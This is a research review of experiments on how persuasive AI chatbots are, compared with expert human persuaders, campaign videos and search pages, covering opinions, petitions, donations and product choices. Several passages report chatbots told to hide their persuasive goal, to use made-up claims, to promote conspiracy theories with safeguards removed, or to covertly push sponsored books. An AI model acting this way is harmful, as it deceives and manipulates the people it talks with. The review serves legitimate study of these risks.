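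Study 1 had three groups of human persuaders. The researchers recruited ordinary members of the survey platform Prolific as a baseline. To find talented persuaders, they ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific members held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Study 3 added 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

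The researchers tried to help the human persuaders compete with the AI. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, and the three skilled groups competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. This bonus averaged £8 to £8.50.

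| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect over active control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific members | £12, plus £10 for the top tenth | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24, plus prizes and bonuses | about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30, plus prizes and bonuses | about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
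| 19 professional canvassers | £140, plus prizes | issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Every human group persuaded people, but the AI persuaded them more. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.5 points either side of each figure, so even the AI's lead over the debaters is well above zero. The AI's own effect is about 12.9 points over the active control, calculated by adding a human group's effect to the AI's lead over that group.

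These leads come from a model that uses one average AI effect for Studies 1 to 3. When the team let the effect vary between studies, the AI's lead over the debaters rose from 4.6 to 6.0 points, because the AI did better than its average in Study 1. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which model a quoted figure comes from.

People who initially opposed the position were also more likely to support it after talking with the AI (48%) than after talking with human persuaders (24% to 34%, depending on the group). Some people cross the midpoint of a scale between two surveys without hearing any argument, so 48% overstates the AI's effect. The 16.5-percentage-point difference between AI and human persuaders is the safer figure.

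An average could hide a few exceptional humans, so the team also estimated each persuader's effect, using data from Study 1 and a follow-up in which it coached the debaters. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. The method pulls extreme values toward the group average, which makes outliers less likely to appear, so the team repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three persuaders then scored significantly above the AI, but about 16 would do so by chance if all 318 were exactly as good as the AI.

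The AI had an advantage on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The advantage was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the position, at 8.7 points for the 25th percentile of starting attitudes and 3.7 for the 75th. The team notes that this difference may partly be a ceiling effect.

In these experiments, AI beat experts at typed conversation. The main open question is whether it would beat the same people face to face. Canvassers and debaters developed their skills by speaking, often to people they could see, but here they typed to strangers and could not start writing until the other person's message had arrived. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

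The conversations were also unusually long for political persuasion, with a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to reproduce outside a survey, where people can ignore a campaign's chatbot or close the window after one message.

### Recent models against campaign videos

Campaigns are more likely to be deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or an advert than choosing between a chatbot and a champion debater. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots directly with adverts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues: whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The chatbots, which ran on Claude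 Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, argued for the tuition policy and against the wage increase.

People answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to whether or not they agreed with the chatbot's side. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people in agreement by 20.3 percentage points compared with a placebo group that watched an unrelated video. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. All four models had larger effects than the campaign-style video, from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

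The minimum-wage comparison is weaker. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the placebo group and used a video effect of 9.7 points from an earlier study. They gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead shrinks by about half, from 7.7 points to 3.9, which is a little over two standard errors. That calculation also assumes that the two studies differed in no other important way.

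Even the immigration result compares a chatbot and a video that differed in several ways at once. The video had a human voice and moving pictures, which the chatbot lacked, but it couldn't answer the viewer as the chatbot could. They also made different arguments, at different lengths. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words in a conversation, which would take about four minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, while a one-minute video has room for about 150 words at that pace. The experiment can help a campaign choose between these two products, but it can't show that text persuades better than speech or video. A fair test of that would have an actor read out the chatbot's side of a conversation, or show the video's script as text.

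The same researchers ran another experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. This time, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The experiment had no video group, so it helps to rank the models but not to compare them with adverts. Across both experiments, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

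### Earlier results and what changed

As recently as 2025, the evidence did not clearly favour AI over human persuaders. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues tested GPT-4 against humans in live conversations about political topics, both with and without personal information about the participant. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had cash incentives. They measured whether participants followed the persuader's advice in a quiz, which is different from changing a political opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues read the two studies as suggesting that some chatbots could match or surpass ordinary online workers, but neither study tested expert persuaders.

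Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined both of these studies with five others, giving 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was almost zero and not significant (g = 0.02, p = 0.53), where g is a version of d corrected for small samples.

The estimates varied widely around this average, however. About 76% of the variation was more than chance would produce, so AI performed better in some settings than in others. The researchers tested whether the AI model, the topic or the format (conversation or single message) explained the differences. None was significant alone. Together, the three accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, but with only 12 estimates, a statistical model with several factors can fit well by chance.

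The effects of model and format are also very hard to separate in these studies, because only GPT-4 appeared in both formats. All five estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single written messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Two of the estimates measured how effective people thought a vaccination message was, rather than persuasion in the strict sense.

Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, before most of the models in the newer experiments came out. Their result is a reasonable summary of the technology up to that point, but not a reliable estimate for current chatbots.

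Two comparisons suggest that better models account for some of the change. Chen's team found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in an earlier experiment with an older Claude model, but found a clear AI advantage in a similar setting with newer models. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary Prolific members on the same terms as Schoenegger and colleagues had, and the AI beat those members by 8.2 points. Better incentives for the earlier humans are therefore unlikely to explain why the older results were closer, although the tasks differed too much for a precise comparison.

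Moving from single messages to conversations may also have made AI more persuasive, by giving it more time to make its case. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that when LLMs wrote messages about controversial US issues, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

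### Which effects can be compared

All outcomes in this table were measured immediately after the conversation or video. Effects are given in points on a 0–100 scale or, for Chen and colleagues, as percentage-point differences in the share of people who agreed.

| Experiment | Outcome scale | Comparison group | Time of measurement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | 0–100 candidate preference | opposing chatbot | immediate | 2.9 |
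| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 0–100 candidate preference | opposing chatbot | immediate | 10.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 0–100 candidate preference | opposing chatbot | immediate | 9.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts, moderate views | 0–100 ballot position | opposing chatbot | immediate | 22.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts, strong opponents | 0–100 ballot position | control chatbot | immediate | 14.8 |
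| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts, strong supporters | 0–100 ballot position | control chatbot | immediate | 5.6 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | 0–100 policy agreement | neutral chat | immediate | 12.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human groups | 0–100 policy agreement | neutral chat | immediate | 4.7 to 8.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, AI, immigration | share who agree | unrelated video | immediate | 20.3 |
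| Chen and colleagues, campaign video, immigration | share who agree | unrelated video | immediate | 13.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, AI, minimum wage | share who agree | unrelated video or blank page | immediate | 13.6 |

The safest comparisons are between AI and human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and between the chatbots and the video on immigration. In both cases, the researchers randomly assigned people from one pool, asked them all the same questions, and used a single control group.

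The effect was larger in Canada and Poland than in the US, and the comparison is fair because all three election results use the same scale and type of comparison group. The reason for the difference is harder to identify because the instructions and topics also differed between the countries. The Massachusetts figure for people with moderate views also compares opposing chatbots, but unlike the election figures, it excludes people with strong opinions.

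Comparing the election results with those of Hackenburg and colleagues requires halving the gap between the opposing chatbots. That gives about 5 points for Canada and Poland, compared with 12.9 for the AI arguing about British policies. The remaining difference could come from the subject, since people may hold firmer views about a party leader than about a policy, or from longer conversations or newer models.

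The percentages from Chen and colleagues are not directly comparable with the other results. For example, if 20% of participants move one step on the five-point scale, from neutral to agreement, and nobody else moves, the share who agree rises by 20 percentage points. If the five possible answers are instead evenly spaced from 0 to 100, each step is 25 points, so the average rises by only 5 points.

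## Finding out which parts of a text conversation persuade

A text chatbot replies within a second, writes at length, cites facts, stays polite and responds to what the person has just said. Any of these could explain why it changes minds. To find out which ones matter, researchers randomly assign people to versions of the same chatbot designed to differ in one respect. They can add a feature, such as facts about the participant, or remove one, which they call an ablation. An ablation rarely changes only one thing, because a chatbot that can't cite evidence, for example, fills its messages with something else.

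A weaker method is to search the transcripts for features that go with large changes of opinion. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of their conversations on ten strategies. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was the strategy most strongly linked to attitude change. But the researchers warn that people's receptiveness may have shaped what the chatbot wrote. For example, a chatbot may suggest a petition mainly to people who are already persuaded.

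### Model size, training and prompts

The largest set of randomised comparisons comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect, on a 100-point scale.

| Change | Compared with | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 200-word message by GPT-4o | 2.9 |
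| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing in initial training | smaller model | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 | GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the best reply, open models | same models without selection | 2.3 |
| Selecting the best reply, commercial models | same models without selection | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | same models without this training | 0.3 (not significant) |
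| Information about the participant | no such information | 0.4 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | prompt to be persuasive | 2.3 |

Larger models persuaded more when the team gave them all the same conversational training. Among commercial models, which developers train further in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), both probably much larger. The team also tested another version of GPT-4o, which is probably the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions most likely comes from OpenAI's later training.

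The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment barely helped. In the other method, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. With this selection, a small Llama model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

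The prompt that emphasised information worked best of the eight, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The prompts to use deep canvassing or moral arguments did worse than the basic one. The team then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims had larger effects, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

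Claim density explained less than half (44%) of the differences in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the three experiments. Selecting the best reply added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points that selection added.

Chen and colleagues also tested exactly the same information prompt in two American experiments and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it reduced the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and with GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The researchers conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok, but in their first experiment those gains were under one percentage point and well within what chance could produce. They also found no link between attitude change and how prominently a chatbot used sources and numbers. Their measure was a rating of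 prominence, not a count of claims, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the British result, but it suggests that telling a model to cite evidence is not a dependable way to make it more persuasive.

### Making the AI write like a debater

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues manipulated the amount of information more directly. When the AI beat elite debaters in Study 1, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI's replies were over five times as long and almost instant, so its throughput, the amount of content delivered in a given time, was much higher. Study 2 tried to close this gap by lowering the AI's throughput and raising the debaters'.

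Forty-three of the human debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's views. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

For the AI side, the team held replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The software made people wait about 92 seconds for each reply. To keep the average length on track, the team calculated each day's word target like this:

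new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the average length the team wanted (51 words), M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the AI had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. The AI's actual final average was 55 words.

| Persuader in Study 2 | Words per reply | Wait per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect over active control |
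|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | about 13.8 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | about 9.7 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.6 | 9.7 points |

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5) and erased its lead over the coached debaters. The AI still kept about 70% of its effect and matched the best result that any human group achieved.

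The team randomly assigned people to the constrained or unconstrained AI, so the limits caused the 4.2-point loss. Early departures don't explain it, since people in both groups stayed for about six and a half turns. Because the limits changed reply length and delay together, the experiment can't separate the effect of reading less from the effect of waiting a minute and a half for every reply. This matters for speech, where a short reply need not be slow. Adding two groups, one with short, fast replies and one with long, slow replies, would separate the two effects.

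The evidence that claims in particular made the difference is correlational, because the team did not randomise the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. In a regression that controlled for the number of claims and left out the constrained AI, AI and human persuaders differed by about one point, which was not statistically significant. But persuaders who made more claims may also have chosen better arguments or had more receptive partners.

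The coached debaters fit this explanation poorly. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. The debaters' extra claims also added only 1.0 point of persuasion, which was not significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

Participants' ratings offer some support for the idea that information helps persuade. People rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unconstrained one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. They also rated it 6 to 7 points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood, so the limits did not affect information alone.

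### Taking the facts out of conspiracy dialogues

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments in which a short conversation with an AI made people less confident in a conspiracy theory they believed, a kind of belief that many psychologists thought evidence could not shift. The effects were large (d = 0.79 and 1.15) and had several possible explanations, including that the researchers had described the AI to participants as neutral.

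Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the treatment apart. Participants described a theory they found convincing and explained why. A model summarised it in a sentence, and they rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who started at 50 or above. In the first study, 1,290 Americans talked with GPT-4, and the main versions were:

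| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nothing | 333 | 10.9 points |
| Just-the-Facts | AI aims to inform instead of persuade | 127 | 11.6 points |
| Concise | AI keeps replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 points |
| Adversarial | participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 points |
| Overt | participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 points |
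| No Facts | AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 points |

Only the No Facts version clearly did worse than the baseline, by 7.2 points after adjustment for starting belief (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4). The other results are less conclusive than they look, because groups of this size gave the study 80% power only for differences of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. The results can rule out neutrality or a friendly tone as the source of nearly all of the effect, but the study could easily have missed a contribution of 2 or 3 points.

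The No Facts chatbot made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It relied instead on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Its opening message built as much rapport as the baseline's, but rapport without evidence was not enough to persuade people.

Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make its writing worse in general, so the loss of persuasion may not measure the value of the facts alone. They were discussing the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots that had to avoid facts were also much less persuasive, but the objection applies to other ablations of this kind. The Just-the-Facts version partly answers it, because its evidence had about the same effect even though it built much less rapport than the baseline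 and had no instruction to persuade.

### Why shorter replies cost so little here

The concise chatbot wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, with no sign that it was less persuasive. This cut was very different from the one in the British study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The concise chatbot still averaged nearly 200 words in each of its three replies, over three times the length of the constrained AI's, and people didn't have to wait 92 seconds for each one.

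The concise chatbot mainly cut material other than claims. The number of claims it made fell by a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, while the constrained AI's fell by two-thirds. The concise chatbot's opening message contained only slightly less factual rebuttal but much less rapport-building.

If the logarithmic relationship from the British experiments also applied here, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. The conspiracy study was far too small to detect a loss of that size. Its credible interval for the concise version runs from 1.5 points worse than the baseline to 6.9 points better, so the predicted loss is barely compatible with the data.

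The effect of adding more facts may also depend on the subject. Someone who believes the moon landing was fake often has a particular reason, such as the flag that seems to wave. Explaining that a rod held the flag up may persuade them more than ten other facts about Apollo. Opinions on a policy can rest on many considerations, so additional arguments may have more effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount, but they haven't yet varied the two separately.

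### Conversation and personalisation

If conversations persuade mainly through their content, a good written message should have much of the same effect. In the second study in *Just the Facts*, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message that addressed the person's own theory had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%). In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the 200-word messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, although they contained much less material.

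Argyle and colleagues tested both interaction and personalisation in two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and one about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position with one of four approaches: a generic message, a message tailored to their characteristics and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for change. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The interview tended to be the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration views. The experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any gain from tailoring or interaction was probably smaller than that.

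These results may differ because some conversations supplied more new information than others. Argyle and colleagues checked one-sentence summaries of the AI's arguments and found that the content was much the same in every version. The exchanges also lasted only a few minutes at most. A conversation may add little if it repeats the arguments of a message, but a nine-minute conversation can introduce new ones. The interview supplied no new information, which fits its poor performance.

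Personalisation can mean giving the model a profile before the conversation starts, or having it respond to what someone has actually said. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of using profiles in 2025, drawing on people's starting opinions, their reasons and up to nine demographic and political details, and no method added more than one point. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Any competent chatbot responds to what someone says without needing a profile. Because this was possible in both groups of the profile experiments, they can't show how much it adds to persuasion.

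### What people believe about the chatbot

Two experiments kept the chatbot's instructions the same and changed only what participants knew or believed about it. If persuasion depended only on what the chatbot said, those changes should have had no effect.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT corrected people's economic misconceptions 28% less after a strong warning that it was biased against their party. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect, so people were reacting to the idea of a political opponent rather than to a reminder to be careful. In the transcripts, people who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

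Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found an even larger drop. They recruited 1,500 people in the UK for conversations about policies on which earlier research had found strong effects. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference. Support rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

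The Overt version in *Just the Facts* also revealed the AI's goal, but the estimated loss was only 1.8 points, and the data make a loss of half the effect unlikely. Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also revealed that a campaign had told it to conceal this. Learning about the concealment may have caused much of the loss in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the disclosure. The settings also differed, since the first chatbot rebutted a conspiracy theory and the second promoted a campaign's policy.

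### Whether it helps to be right

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive set-ups also tended to be the least accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

False claims could have caused the extra persuasion or been a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the team told a Llama model to use made-up information. The effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary information prompt, which was not a significant difference. The test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

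*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive when they argue for true positions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The experiments had no neutral control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief after unrelated conversations.

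| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

When it was free to lie, GPT-4o was on average as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. But debunking produced more very large changes. With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promoting.

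Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it almost two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at debunking them. Part of the reason is that in 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still mislead people with true statements by stressing suspicious details and leaving out the context. It made almost as many relevant claims per conversation as the standard version (12.0 compared with 12.6), so the quality of the available arguments must matter as well as their number.

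GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such an instruction. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and belief in that group fell by 14.0 points. Among the three models that mostly complied, a higher rate of false claims did not go with greater persuasion. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more.

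People seem to be poor at noticing false claims during a conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the arguments of the chatbot promoting the conspiracy theory as stronger than those of the chatbot debunking it.

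After the first conspiracy experiment, a chatbot told participants in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Because the correction came immediately and combined an admission with new evidence, it isn't clear how well evidence alone would work weeks later.

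## Checking whether the effect reaches behaviour, lasts and appears in ordinary use

Most of the results so far come from survey questions that people answered straight after a conversation researchers had paid them to have. A campaign or charity needs people to act on their new opinion, often weeks later, and has to persuade them without paying them to listen. Researchers have now tested text chatbots under each of these conditions. The chatbots do well at getting people to take simple actions, but their effects fade a great deal, and the one long experiment in everyday use found almost no effect.

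### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. AI models tried to get each person to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. After about seven minutes of conversation, participants could open the petition, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

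The table shows how people who talked with the persuasive AI differed from a control group that talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Outcome | Study 1 (8,000 responses) | Study 2 (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Gave study money to the organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
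| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | not measured |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking result is fragile, because it loses significance when the petition on child poverty is excluded. The effect on signing was fairly consistent across petitions and AI models. The researchers also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that their effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although those studies varied a lot.

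People are less likely to give their name and email address just to please a researcher than to move a slider on a survey. But the AI was instructed to get people to sign, so the persuasive conversation included a direct request as well as arguments, while the control group got only the offer at the end. Some of the effect could come from being asked more than once, and a third group that read a short written request could show how much.

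### Opinions and actions respond to different things

The petition experiments found no sign that the versions of a chatbot that change opinions most also produce the most action. If they did, researchers could keep using opinion surveys to compare chatbots. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in Study 1, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in Study 2, it was 0.18.

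These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The correlations are also across versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign than someone whose opinion didn't.

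The results are more convincing for the information prompt, which worked best for changing opinions in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In Study 1 of the petition experiments, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better at getting signatures. In Study 2, it was again among the best at changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 percentage points.

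The most effective strategy for increasing signing, at 23.7 points, let the model choose from all the others. Next came helping people plan exactly when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6 points). All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points, so the choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation at all.

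A likely reason for the mismatch is that the conversations affected people differently. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters may already know the issue well and need only a reason to act. In their US election experiment, Lin and colleagues found a similar split between changing people's preferred candidate and encouraging them to vote.

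A ranking of chatbots by how much they change opinions may therefore not hold for behaviour. The same is true of a comparison between text and voice.

### Raising money for charity

In Study 4 of their 2026 comparison of AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

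The canvassers had the same pay and prizes as those in Study 3. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the petition experiments. In a conversation about child poverty, this would mean explaining what a given sum would do for a child rather than how many children are poor.

People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. This is correct for these averages, but the ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect is small and imprecise. The difference between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), is more reliable.

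Most of Claude's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. Claude raised the share of people who donated by only 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher.

Claude's effect was also much larger than the effect on donations in the petition experiments, where people gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus. The AI in those experiments was trying to get a signature, and the donation was a side effect, whereas the whole conversation in Study 4 was about giving money. The newer model and the well-known charity could also have contributed to the larger effect.

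These results show that AI's advantage over human persuaders is not limited to opinions. They are weaker evidence about fundraising in general, because the canvassers again had to type instead of speaking, and participants gave away no more than £1 of the money they had received minutes earlier. Someone who donates 60 pence of a bonus might refuse to set up a monthly payment from their bank account.

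### Steering people toward a product

Advertisers have a different problem from campaigns, because a shopper has often already decided to choose something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to pick one from a large catalogue of real Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random pick would be sponsored about 20% of the time.

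Some people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others asked a chatbot for recommendations, which appeared in a row they could swipe through. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
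| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promotes them and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of sponsored books among the books each person identified as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

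The paper's headline comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, is between two versions that differ in both the interface and the sales pitch. The versions in the second and third rows differ only in the pitch, since both used the same chatbot window and put sponsored books first. Between those two, the pitch added 34.4 percentage points. Switching from search to a chatbot without a pitch added 4.4 points, which was not significant.

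The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was also not a significant difference. Telling the model to be subtle reduced them by 20.5 points, because a chatbot that has to look impartial can't push as hard. The subtle chatbot still led to more sponsored choices than the one with neutral descriptions, and few people noticed the persuasion.

Participants did not buy anything. To find out how much they valued the book they chose, the researchers offered them $1 for it. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. If people kept sponsored books at about the average rate of 35%, roughly 21 in 100 ended up with one after talking with the promoting chatbot, compared with 8 in 100 after using the search page.

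Most participants therefore preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and it is easier to redirect a choice that people don't care much about. The chatbots changed which book people picked but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not make them more likely to keep a book.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In all three versions with a pitch, the share who kept their book fell by about five points, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. After the search page, it fell by 1.2 points (not significant). The rest still kept their book, which suggests that many of them really were interested in it.

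### A chatbot that barely changed environmental habits

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, found much less. They randomly assigned about 1,200 American adults to a chatbot that promoted environmentally friendly behaviour, a personalised version of the chatbot, or a fixed text. Each format used one of four strategies, such as moral appeals or asking people to imagine their future selves. After exclusions, 1,129 remained.

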